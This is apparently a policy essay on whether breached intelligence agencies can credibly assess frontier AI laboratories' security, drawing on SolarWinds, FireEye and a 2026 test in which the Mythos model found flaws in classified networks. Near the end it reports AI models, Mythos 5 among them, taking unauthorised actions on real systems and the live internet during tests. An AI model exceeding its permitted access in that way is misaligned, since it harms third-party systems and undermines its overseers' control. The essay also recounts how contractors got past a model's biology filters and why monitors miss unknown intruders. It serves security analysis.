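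GAO gave the number of agencies without naming them. The victims included the Justice Department and Homeland Security. The hackers reached the email of senior Homeland Security officials, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2021).

The hackers chose victims for their intelligence value, so an organisation that received the compromised update but was not attacked further had not necessarily defended itself well. CRN's *SolarWinds Hacked From Inside U.S., 100+ Orgs Compromised* reported that many of the companies the hackers pursued were technology firms whose products could carry further attacks. A frontier AI laboratory would be an obvious target for similar attacks today, since it has valuable files and many businesses use its products.

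### Why EINSTEIN saw nothing

CISA protects civilian agencies partly with EINSTEIN, a system that monitors the internet traffic entering and leaving their networks. In *EINSTEIN*, CISA compares the system to security at the entrance to a government building. The first version works like a camera that records the cars and detects unusual changes in their number. The second checks the cars against a watch list and raises an alarm when one matches.

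EINSTEIN, which FedScoop described as a $6 billion programme, raised no alarm. Its watch list could only catch threats that someone had already identified, and nobody had identified the servers behind the Orion backdoor. CISA's other main programme, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, also failed. CyberScoop noted that neither programme was meant to stop spies who used corrupted software.

Wales defended EINSTEIN at a Senate hearing, saying it "continues to perform as it was designed", MeriTalk reported. He added that no intrusion detection system had caught the attack, and that FireEye had not used one to find its own intruder. He wanted to add tools to look for threats inside agencies' networks.

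His defence is accurate, but the CIA could have said the same of DevLAN, which met every requirement when Schulte stole from it. The government had spent billions on equipment that recognised known threats, but foreign intelligence services try not to resemble known threats. Someone at CISA or in Congress should have asked earlier whether equipment designed that way could detect them.

Private industry did little better. Knake, the former White House official who had doubted the worst predictions about OPM, argued in *Most Tools Failed to Detect the SolarWinds Malware* that commercial security products had mostly missed the attack as well. He also complained that companies that had promised to cooperate had not done so when it mattered. CISA's failure to detect the attack is therefore weak evidence that it is less skilled than the private firms that might assess a laboratory in its place.

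EINSTEIN became useful once private companies had told CISA what to look for. It then detected suspicious traffic from a handful of civilian agencies, which helped CISA identify more victims, as a CISA official explained in Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack*.

### Agencies that could not check

CISA told agencies to search for signs of the hackers. GAO collected the answers that 23 large civilian agencies gave about themselves.

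| Question | Yes | No | Not applicable or no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the agency seen unusual activity on its networks? | 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Had it performed a forensic analysis? | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Did it have enough records to work out what had happened? | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Some agencies that found nothing unusual may have had too few records to detect an intrusion. Officials told GAO that some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, while the hackers had been in some networks for months before anyone noticed. Of the 12 agencies that sent GAO their lessons from the attack, eight said gaps in their logs had slowed the response. Gaps in the CIA's logs had also prevented it from measuring Schulte's theft.

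An executive order in May 2021 called for a review board to study the attack and led the White House budget office to set government-wide rules for keeping logs. In December 2023, GAO found that agencies had improved their preparations for intrusions but still had not fully met those rules.

### The Justice Department's early sign

At least one department may have had a chance to expose the campaign much sooner. Techzine's *‘Department of Justice already knew of SolarWinds hack in May 2020’*, which summarises a Wired investigation, reports that Justice Department staff noticed suspicious traffic on their own systems in May 2020, before the department had signed a full contract with SolarWinds. The department had publicly said that it learned of the hack on 24 December.

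Techzine's headline claims too much. Noticing odd traffic is different from knowing that a foreign service has corrupted a supplier's updates, and Techzine reports that the department did not appear to understand what it had seen. Wired also relied on unnamed sources. If those sources were right, the department still gave the public an incomplete account of when the trouble began.

The missed chance matters more than the date in judging an assessor. In May the Justice Department had an observation from inside a network the hackers were using, which EINSTEIN lacked. FireEye found the campaign about six months later by starting from a similarly small oddity.

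### Whether the law excuses the NSA

The NSA did not warn anyone either. Its director, General Paul Nakasone, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2021 that foreign hackers were exploiting a "blind spot". By law the agency collects intelligence abroad and not inside the United States (Michigan Public, 2021), and the SolarWinds hackers had worked from U.S. servers. Nakasone said the problem was that "we can't see all the dots", rather than a failure to connect them, The Record reported.

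Nextgov's *Director Says NSA's Domestic Surveillance Authority 'Rightly' Limited* (2021) gives the NSA director's argument in more detail. Foreign hackers can rent a server from an American internet company, use it and shut it down before the authorities can get a warrant to watch it. Even so, he said the limit on the NSA's domestic surveillance was right and did not ask Congress to lift it. He suggested, among other alternatives, requiring internet companies to check who their customers are.

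The legal limit on domestic surveillance excuses the NSA for not seeing traffic between a victim and a server in, say, Virginia. It does not excuse the government as a whole, because the FBI can carry out surveillance inside the country, as Nakasone pointed out. A server may go offline before a warrant arrives, but the hackers stayed in some networks for months. Nobody was looking for them in that time, so nobody had reason to seek a warrant.

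The limit applies even less to the networks the government owns. Anne Neuberger, who led the NSA's reforms after Snowden, was a White House adviser by February 2021. She blamed privacy rules for the government's poor visibility into private networks, but conceded that "even within federal networks, culture, and authorities inhibit visibility", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Departments can record their own traffic, but many had not done so.

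Nakasone's defence also leaves out the part of the operation that took place abroad. A foreign intelligence service planned the operation, and such services are the NSA's ordinary targets. No law prevented the agency from discovering the plan abroad in 2019. Nothing public suggests that it did, although missing one careful operation is poor evidence of what the NSA can do in general.

The NSA's blind spot inside the United States weakens the case for intelligence agencies as assessors. Their advocates say the agencies know which laboratories foreign hackers are targeting. But the NSA may well see a Russian or Chinese unit preparing an attack, then lose sight of it once it reaches the United States, where most of the laboratories keep their servers. At that point, a laboratory's own logs would matter more than the agency's intelligence.

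The same limit should matter much less to a red team, because a laboratory can invite the testers in. The NSA already advises companies that supply the military, and Nakasone's complaint was about networks the agency could not watch without their owners' involvement.

### The phone call that exposed the hackers

Clients hired FireEye to investigate intrusions and test their defences. In November 2020 its security staff received a lowest-priority alert that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account. Staff asked the employee whether he had a new phone, and he said no.

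FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described the intrusion in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*. FireEye required a second proof of identity at login, a control that OPM had lacked. The intruder already had an employee's credentials and used them to register a phone as that second proof, which let the intruder log in as the employee.

The hackers copied the tools that FireEye's red teams used to test customers' security. DW reported that they were mainly looking for information about FireEye's government customers, though the company said it had so far seen no sign that they had taken customer data.

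FireEye announced the theft of its tools on 8 December. Mandia blamed a "nation with top-tier offensive capabilities" without naming the country, and the company's shares fell by as much as 9.8 percent (Sebenius, 2020, *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*). Mandia did not know whether the hackers meant to use the tools or publish them. FireEye therefore released more than 300 countermeasures that anyone could use to detect or block the tools (SiliconANGLE, 2020).

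FireEye traced its own intruder to the Orion update, and on 13 December SolarWinds acknowledged that hackers had tampered with its software. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, had also alerted the NSA. Paul Nakasone, the agency's director, later said that this helped the NSA corroborate the attack and find "the vulnerability at the root of SolarWinds incident", according to Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach*.

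### Why FireEye's standing survived

Nakasone made those remarks almost a year later, in a speech that praised FireEye's cooperation as an example to others. At the Senate hearing in March 2021, Senator Rob Portman had asked why FireEye found the hackers before the government did. Neither the speech nor the question measures how many customers stayed, but both men treated FireEye as the competent party even though it had just lost its tools.

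FireEye discovered its own breach because an employee followed up an alert that most organisations would have ignored, whereas the NSA and the CIA learned of Snowden's and Schulte's thefts from other people. That gives an assessor's customers some reason to be reassured, since spotting intruders is much of what they pay for.

FireEye also disclosed its breach within weeks. The NSA reportedly kept quiet about its lost firewall tools for three years because it saw nobody using them. FireEye had no evidence that anyone was using its stolen tools either, but it published countermeasures.

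FireEye lost little by publishing countermeasures to its stolen red-team tools. The tools imitated methods that other hackers already used, and by the company's account none exploited a zero-day. The NSA had much more to lose by warning Microsoft about EternalBlue. A private red team that relies on known flaws will find it easier to be candid than an agency whose best tools depend on secrecy, although it may also be a weaker test of a laboratory that has to withstand attacks by states.

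FireEye also had some luck. Soon after its announcement, the public learned that the same hackers had broken into federal agencies, which made FireEye's own breach look less embarrassing. If the theft of its tools had been the only breach discovered, customers might have remembered FireEye mainly for failing to secure itself.

FireEye still failed to keep hackers out of its network, even though it was well defended, and they looked for information about its clients. A laboratory that hired such a firm would have to assume that a foreign intelligence service might break in again and steal the test report. FireEye's conduct suggests that the firm would at least tell the laboratory in time for it to change its passwords and repair the flaws.

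### CISA and the other agencies

Most of the government's victims were civilian departments that do not claim to judge others' security. The hackers' access to their email is weak evidence against the credibility of the NSA, whose role in GAO's account was to help with the response. CISA is the exception among the civilian agencies, because it issues security orders to the others and the attack affected its own network.

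CISA missed the intruders at first but responded skilfully once it had a lead. On 13 December it ordered agencies to disconnect the affected Orion software, and according to Wales, every civilian agency that had reported using it did so within 72 hours. CISA also helped establish how far the intruders had spread, which its predecessor, US-CERT, had failed to do at OPM. The NSA made good use of FireEye's evidence. Both agencies showed that they could investigate an intrusion, which is useful in an assessor, but a laboratory would also want an assessor that can find a weakness without a tip.

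When the hackers got into CISA's main network, the agency had no plan for backup communications and had to "improvise", as FCW's *CISA still has work to do to fix agency weaknesses* (2023) reported. Staff who suspect that an intruder is reading their email need another way to discuss removing the intruder, and an assessor would mark a laboratory down for lacking one. More than two years later, the Homeland Security inspector general found that CISA still had no backup communications plan and was also short of staff and secure working space.

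The custody failures matter to laboratories even though they involved unclassified systems and may seem less serious than the losses at the NSA and the CIA. A laboratory's everyday correspondence with a civilian agency would probably travel over unclassified email, and a spy can learn where to look for weaknesses from a message arranging a test or asking about a late repair.

Wales volunteered that CISA did not know how the hackers had reached some of the victims, but other agencies were less forthcoming. Only five of 24 large agencies declared the attack a major incident, which requires an agency to notify Congress within seven days. Of the 19 that did not, 16 told GAO only that they had not declared one. Some of them may have had nothing to declare, but their poor logs make that hard to confirm.

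Secrecy also slowed information sharing between agencies and companies. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told GAO that sharing information among law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies was difficult and time-consuming because each held it at a different level of classification. CISA had similar trouble passing on data from law enforcement. An AI laboratory that relied on an intelligence agency for warnings could have to wait while officials decided what its staff were allowed to read.

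## Government red teams on government networks, and the 2026 test with Claude Mythos

CISA and the NSA needed FireEye's tip to find the SolarWinds hackers, but both agencies have red teams that look for weaknesses without waiting for a tip. The performance of these teams is more direct evidence of how an agency would test an AI laboratory than the agency's loss of secrets. The public heard about one such test on the government's own classified networks in June 2026, when a senator mentioned it at a banking hearing.

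### What Senator Warner said

On 11 June Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate Banking Committee that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in only hours. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that Warner named General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source. Warner was arguing that the government should require tests of powerful models before their release.

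The Economist quoted him in an article about US restrictions on Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* recounts how social media users soon turned the quotation into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor and the article's author, replied that reading the remark literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He assumed the result depended on using Mythos alongside other tools "under very particular conditions".

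Joshi later posted that a US official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd. The official said the work was part of a red-team exercise to test the security of internal networks, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. By this account, Rudd did speak of hours rather than weeks, so the official was disputing what Mythos had done, not how fast it had worked.

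On 23 June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on the tests. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately respond to questions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

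The accounts agree that the agencies authorised the test, that it covered classified systems and that Mythos was fast. They disagree on whether it broke into anything and on how many systems had flaws. Warner receives classified briefings, but he was arguing for mandatory testing, which gave him a reason to choose the more dramatic version. The officials who gave the milder version had a reason to protect the agencies' reputation, and they may be the same person, which would leave that version with only one source.

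The milder version also leaves open the possibility that Mythos or the human testers exploited the flaws a day later. "Certain vulnerabilities" could mean a few minor bugs or a serious flaw in every network.

### Where the testers started

The speed of the test is hard to interpret without knowing what access the testers started with. If they had an ordinary employee's account and used it to reach other people's secret files within hours, the networks were badly protected. If engineers had handed them software to examine, finding flaws in it within hours would be much weaker evidence that an attacker could reach the files.

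Neither official said what access the testers started with, though the phrase "internal networks" suggests that they were already inside. Agencies keep their classified networks apart from the public internet, so a foreign hacker would first have to cross that gap, perhaps through a recruited employee or a corrupted supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) reports that the exercise involved no intrusion from outside and that nobody claimed it had compromised a real system.

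A test that starts inside the network is still realistic, since Snowden and Schulte both had inside access. If Warner's version is right, an insider with a good enough model might need only hours to reach most of the government's secrets, and the networks' separation from the internet would be providing most of their protection. An AI laboratory cannot rely on such separation to the same extent, because it serves its models to customers over the internet.

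The result also bears on accreditation, because any serious flaws Mythos found were presumably in systems the agencies had approved, as the CIA had approved DevLAN.

### The model's skill and the testers' skill

It is unclear how much credit the agencies' testers deserve, because a moderately skilled team might have got similar results with Mythos. The Next Web reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. The British government's AI Security Institute judged Mythos substantially more capable at hacking than any model it had tested before.

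If so, the test weakens the argument that only an intelligence agency can test a laboratory properly. The agencies got Mythos through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give selected organisations early access. It started with more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and later grew to roughly 150 in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One. Many of these were private companies.

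The Associated Press reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders had written to the government about Mythos models. Their letter described the models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and said many of the signatories regularly used other models for security audits. They wanted the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic, so they had a reason to make Mythos sound ordinary. Even so, their audits show that people outside government also use AI for security testing.

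The agencies would still know more than private testers about how foreign services choose targets and operate. If Joshi's guess about other tools is right, human skill also contributed to the result. The test cannot separate the team's contribution from that of Mythos, because nobody has published what the same team could do without Mythos or what another team could do with it.

### Depending on the laboratory for tools

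The agencies later lost access to Mythos. On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, Anthropic disabled its newest models to comply with the government's export controls. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts learned a week later that they would lose Mythos 5. According to the official who corrected Warner, the NSA's red teams lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

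Other accounts were less drastic. One of Defense One's sources thought the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements, and The Next Web wrote that the agency had authorisation to keep using Mythos on classified networks. The test Rudd described may well have used an earlier version, since Project Glasswing began with Mythos Preview.

If the NSA assessed a laboratory whose products its testers rely on, it might hesitate to give a bad verdict because the laboratory could withdraw the testers' best tool. Defense One reported in August that the NSA wants access to "all" models. That access would make the agency less dependent on any one company but would give it the same conflict of interest with several.

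The government, not Anthropic, was responsible for the loss in June, and the two were already in dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, Reuters reported. The Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" while the NSA was using its model, according to Axios. If the NSA then judged Anthropic's security inadequate, the company could reasonably wonder whether it was being punished. The NSA would need to show its evidence, which is difficult when its methods are secret.

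### What CISA's red teams have published

CISA is more open about its tests. It published an account of SILENTSHIELD, its 2023 assessment of a large, unnamed federal civilian agency. The assessment took about eight months, including three spent working with the agency's staff.

The testers began by imitating skilled state hackers. They aimed to take over the agency's domain, the system that controls logins and computers across its network, and to find routes from there into other networks. After completing their initial objectives, they switched to a wider range of often less sophisticated methods to attract the defenders' attention. They also left the system logs intact so the defenders could investigate.

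The testers would probably not have needed to attract attention if the defenders had already been responding to them. A red team can get into a badly defended network without being very good, so its success may reflect the network's weakness more than the team's skill. The second stage made the test more informative because CISA's testers, by becoming easier to notice, could learn how clumsy an attacker had to be before the agency reacted. A laboratory would benefit from the same exercise, which would show whether its monitoring could catch a criminal gang as well as whether it could stop a state.

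The second account, CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes a test of an organisation that runs critical infrastructure. The testers started from outside, without prior knowledge of its technology. They researched the organisation and sent deceptive emails to employees likely to correspond with outsiders. Some employees ran the files they received, but this did not get the testers into the network. The testers then found a hidden means of controlling a web server, left over from earlier activity.

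This test probably started further from its target than the Mythos exercise, and it gave a more balanced picture of the defences. The organisation's technical controls held when employees made a mistake, but it had overlooked an existing opening. CISA also reported its own failed attempt, which makes the rest of its account more believable.

CISA chooses which tests to publish, and tests in which the red team made no progress would make less useful advisories. The published cases may therefore overstate how often its testers succeed. They are also weak evidence of how well those testers would do against a company whose security was built to stop a foreign intelligence service.

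CISA protected both organisations by withholding their names. That would be harder for an AI laboratory, because only a handful of companies fit the description "a frontier AI developer", and a few technical details might identify the right one. An assessor would probably have to publish less about each laboratory, or combine findings from several.

CISA also got new tools later than the NSA, although parts of it were testing Mythos by late June, according to The Next Web. Axios noted that the Trump administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity. CISA's published tests predate those cuts, so they are better evidence of what the agency could do in 2023 than of what it can do now.

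### A warning from 1997

The NSA has been testing the government's defences for almost thirty years. According to *Nervous System*, a history by the consultancy BRG, the agency's director, Kenneth Minihan, launched a secret exercise called Eligible Receiver in the summer of 1997. In the first phase, a simulation on paper, NSA staff played Iranian, North Korean and Cuban hackers against a defending team from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the FBI and other parts of the government.

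Minihan already had a good idea of what was wrong. Users chose passwords that were easy to guess, and administrators did not fix known flaws. Businesses and the government each expected the other to handle businesses' security. He ran the exercise to shock officials out of their complacency.

Similar faults persisted nearly two decades later. In 2014, attackers used a contractor's stolen password to enter OPM's network, and in 2016 CIA developers were sharing administrator passwords. These cases suggest that a frightening demonstration has a limited effect unless someone has to make the repairs and report on them, though they involved different organisations and systems and do not prove that anyone ignored the lessons of 1997.

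### Finding flaws and repairing them

The Mythos test can be read as evidence that the agencies are good at finding weaknesses, or that they have left their own networks full of them. Both may be true, but the second makes the first less impressive, because an easy target takes less skill to break into. Success against a laboratory that had already repaired its obvious flaws would be better evidence of the testers' skill than success against neglected government systems.

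A red team does not usually own the network it tests. The network's managers can ignore even an excellent report, much as OPM's managers failed to act on their auditors' findings. Unrepaired flaws on the NSA's networks would therefore count against its managers more than its testers, and in a laboratory the company would be responsible for the repairs. But an assessor also has to check that repairs worked, and the NSA wrongly reported some of its own reforms as complete after the Snowden leaks.

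The agencies now have less time to fix flaws. Defense One reported that on 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. Attackers with similar models could find the same flaws as the government's testers.

Some public evidence of repairs emerged in November. On 17 November NSANet, the NSA's classified network, had intermittent outages, and the agency told staff to stagger their arrival at its headquarters, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the trouble to work on flaws in PHP, open-source software that runs websites. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter said his account was generally accurate. WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid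 tech outage concerns* reported that the NSA referred to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its critical work had continued.

Nothing public connects these repairs to the Mythos test, and it was not known whether AI had found the PHP flaw. The outages do show that the NSA was repairing its classified network and that the work could disrupt it. Warner said in a statement that AI was creating pressure to fix flaws "immediately, often all at once", in systems not built for such rapid change. Managers have a reason to postpone repairs that may interrupt intelligence work, and a laboratory would have a similar reason during an expensive training run.

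Clayton and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, both said that the outages at the NSA and elsewhere that month were not an attack. Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee that officials had concluded this after "a great deal of diligence", according to The Vanguard USA. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, wanted a separate team of intelligence professionals to challenge that conclusion and report to Congress by 1 December. Clayton was probably right, and Warner, a Democrat like Schumer, also saw no sign of an attack. But Schumer's request addressed a real problem, since the public had to rely on the intelligence agencies' own account of a failure on an intelligence network.

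The Mythos test raises the same difficulty, and a second test could resolve part of it. Once the managers had made repairs, the testers could repeat the test with the same starting access to see which flaws they could still exploit. The NSA could then publish how many flaws the first test found and how many remained, without identifying any system. Its inspector general already publishes lists of unfinished security recommendations, so releasing these figures would not be a big change.

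## The records of private testers, review boards and the AI laboratories

A laboratory that does not trust an intelligence agency to test it could hire a private tester, submit to an outside reviewer or judge its own security. The agencies' failures matter less if these alternatives have no better record.

### The laboratories' rating

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL-3, short of the level needed to stop a state's hackers. It cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to it, according to Daily Sabah.

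Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who wants the laboratories to receive classified threat assessments, was harsher. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as telling the newspaper that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3." Rosen has studied both companies' security and now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to *Financial Times*, Newmoney's Greek account of the story. Her view supports that of the anonymous sources, although she may have relied on the same assessments.

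Neither Daily Sabah nor Gupta named the assessors, which makes the rating hard to use. A red team that tried to reach the weights would give much better evidence than a consultant who sent the companies a questionnaire. The assessors could also have been working for the companies, for the government or independently. Until someone identifies them, outsiders cannot judge how skilled they were or how well they are protecting their notes.

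The rating also measures only how well the companies could resist an attack. Newmoney pointed out that it was not a finding that anyone had stolen a model. A theft might still have gone undetected.

In World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, Rosen said that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can reach. She said these measures would slow the work of refining models and carry a real economic cost. The CIA's hackers had kept DevLAN, the network that Schulte stole from, outside central control so they could work faster. A laboratory has the same temptation, and its competitors may release a better model while it is isolating its servers.

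Anne Neuberger, who led reforms at the NSA after Snowden, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and "should frankly be required to" do it. A requirement would help, but the NSA's unfinished reforms suggest that someone also has to check the work.

### What Anthropic admitted

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, according to Gupta. The company said it was investing in stronger safeguards and did not believe any leading AI developer had reached the necessary level of protection.

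The last claim is convenient for Anthropic, since it implies that customers who dislike its security would not find better elsewhere. The Financial Times report is consistent with the claim as it applies to OpenAI, but does not cover Google DeepMind or the other developers. Anthropic also cannot know its rivals' defences as well as it knows its own.

Anthropic's judgement of its own security looks more reliable. The Financial Times' sources gave much the same verdict four months later, though this is weaker confirmation if the assessors based their rating on what Anthropic told them.

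The security blog rud.is (2026) found a more specific weakness in the August report. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive clusters, the groups of linked computers that run its most important work. Auditors had found a similar gap at the NSA in 2016. If an Anthropic employee copied files from an unmonitored cluster, the company might have as much trouble as the NSA did in working out what was taken.

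The blog also noted that Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation only. The difference is that Fable 5 has more filters to block dangerous requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, and could run it without the filters. An assessor would have to hold the servers for the public model to the same standard as those for the restricted one.

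A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model through the company's service, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's strongest. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

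Anthropic learned of the contractors' misuse of their access from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not get into the company's core networks, so the incident is poor evidence about how well Anthropic guards its weights. It counts against the company's ability to detect misuse by people it has let in, because Anthropic acted only after the tip.

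Anthropic has been fairly candid about this. In the same report it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. He added that this held only if the company was not silently omitting the worst of it. Nobody outside Anthropic can check that, whereas the NSA's inspector general can look at the agency's files before publishing an opinion of them.

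Disclosure also distorts comparisons between laboratories. Anthropic's published failures make it look worse than a rival that had the same failures but did not report them, so a customer who judged laboratories by counting incidents would penalise Anthropic for reporting them.

### Discoveries that a thief could memorise

A foreign intelligence service might now want secrets other than model weights from an AI laboratory. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about recent discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive information. Quantum computers, which are still in development, could solve some of the mathematical problems on which much of today's encryption depends.

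The same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The three bodies had consulted the companies and concluded that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to current encryption. The two announcements are compatible, because replacing encryption across a government takes years and has to start before anyone can break the existing encryption.

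Some press coverage claimed more than the agencies had. According to Gupta, officials had disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards. The NSA mentioned discoveries but named no company and did not say that anyone had turned the discoveries into working software. Anthropic said that week that it had found a method that quantum computers could use even against the newer encryption meant to resist them. CBS News cited a group of specialists who said such threats remain largely hypothetical.

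CBS News also pointed out that thieves might steal the laboratories' code-breaking methods. According to World Journal, a hostile state that obtained them could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data.

One of the laboratories' advantages over the NSA is the size of the files they have to protect, but this doesn't help them protect a mathematical method. Such a method might fill only a few pages, and an employee could memorise it. RAND's levels describe how well a laboratory protects its weights, so even a laboratory at SL-4 might guard such a discovery badly. An assessor would need to ask who knows about it and where they discuss it.

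Unlike with EternalBlue, the NSA warned the public, in general terms, soon after the companies came forward. However, it had less to gain from silence, because the companies already knew of the weakness and could have published it themselves. There is no public evidence of whether the agency is using the discoveries against foreign communications.

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. A laboratory that sends its assessor an encrypted list of weaknesses should assume that a foreign service may be storing the message.

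### Private testers

FireEye, which detected and disclosed its own breach in 2020, is the strongest example in favor of private testers. KeyPoint, whose login hackers used to get into the Office of Personnel Management, and U.S. Information Services, which reviewed Snowden's clearance, performed much worse. Both companies vetted people and did not test networks, but their records are relevant because an assessor would have to judge how well an AI laboratory vets its staff.

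Private companies have also made mistakes while testing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that on 30 July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's testing environment.

The British government's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in the same period. It reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The private company had given its model internet access through a setup error, whereas the institute had done so deliberately and then failed to supervise the model properly. Anthropic had supplied both testers with models that lacked their usual safeguards against hacking, so it shares some responsibility for how closely the models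 were watched.

These incidents involved tests of models, and a firm can test a laboratory's network without running the laboratory's models. But the best testers now use such models as tools, as the NSA's red teams did with Mythos. A laboratory that admits a red team, whether private or from the NSA, should therefore ask how the team keeps its tools out of other people's systems.

Private testers can probably find most of the flaws that a criminal gang would use. It is harder to judge how well they find the flaws a state would use, because they usually lack clearances and their clients rarely let them publish their findings. The public therefore knows more about the skill of the NSA's hackers, whose tools leaked, than about that of most commercial testers.

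A private firm also depends on the company that pays it. There are only a few frontier laboratories, so a firm that specialised in testing them could lose much of its income by giving one a failing assessment. The NSA's interest in access to the laboratories' models creates a comparable problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah. He wanted them to assess models' capabilities and safety measures, which might not include the protection of the weights.

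### Reviewers with few secrets of their own

Auditors and investigators who review a failure afterwards are another alternative. Much of what the public knows about the government's breaches comes from their reports, including those by House staff on the OPM breach, GAO on SolarWinds and the Defense Department inspector general on the NSA's reforms.

These reviewers had no hacking tools to protect, so they lacked the NSA's reason to leave a flaw out of a report. They can also ask routine questions, such as whether a list of administrators exists, without special knowledge of foreign spies. The answers to such questions revealed serious weaknesses at both OPM and the NSA.

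A reviewer with few secrets of its own may still be unable to be open. The inspector general's report on the NSA remained classified for months because it contained the agency's information. A reviewer that examined a laboratory thoroughly would soon hold the same dangerous material as the NSA would, and would have less experience protecting it. It could avoid this by reading the sensitive records on the laboratory's premises and keeping only its conclusions, but it would then have trouble defending a harsh verdict that the laboratory disputed.

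Reviewers also depend on what others have recorded and are willing to share, as the House investigators and GAO both found. Congress could at least complain to the heads of uncooperative agencies, but a reviewer without legal powers would have to rely on a laboratory's goodwill.

Some gaps would remain even with full cooperation. A reviewer cannot know that a foreign service is preparing to recruit one of the laboratory's engineers unless an intelligence agency tells it. It may also not know which models exist. Axios reported that Anthropic had described an unreleased model, "Model 2", as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and does not intend to release. The company volunteered this, and a reviewer working from a list of public products would not have known to ask where Model 2's weights were stored.

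## Whether a breach disqualifies an assessor, and who should judge the laboratories

None of the alternatives to the intelligence agencies has a clearly better record, so the agencies' breaches rule them out only if a breach makes an organisation unfit to judge others. People who think it does are relying on something like this argument:

1. Hackers or insiders have stolen the agency's secrets.
2. An agency that loses its secrets does not practise good security.
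3. An organisation that does not practise good security cannot judge anyone else's.
4. Therefore the agency cannot judge the security of AI laboratories.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Nobody disputes that the NSA and the CIA have lost secrets, though it was OPM that lost the clearance files. The other two premises are much weaker.

### Whether a breach means bad security

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, pointed out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that an attacker can fail many times and needs to succeed only once. An organisation's record of breaches therefore depends on how often people attack it as well as on how well it defends itself.

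Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency faces 3,000 serious attempts to breach it and has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95 percent. A small company that has only a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, but faces ten of them, has about a 10 percent chance of being breached. Each attempt is ten times as likely to succeed against the company, but the agency is much more likely to have been breached.

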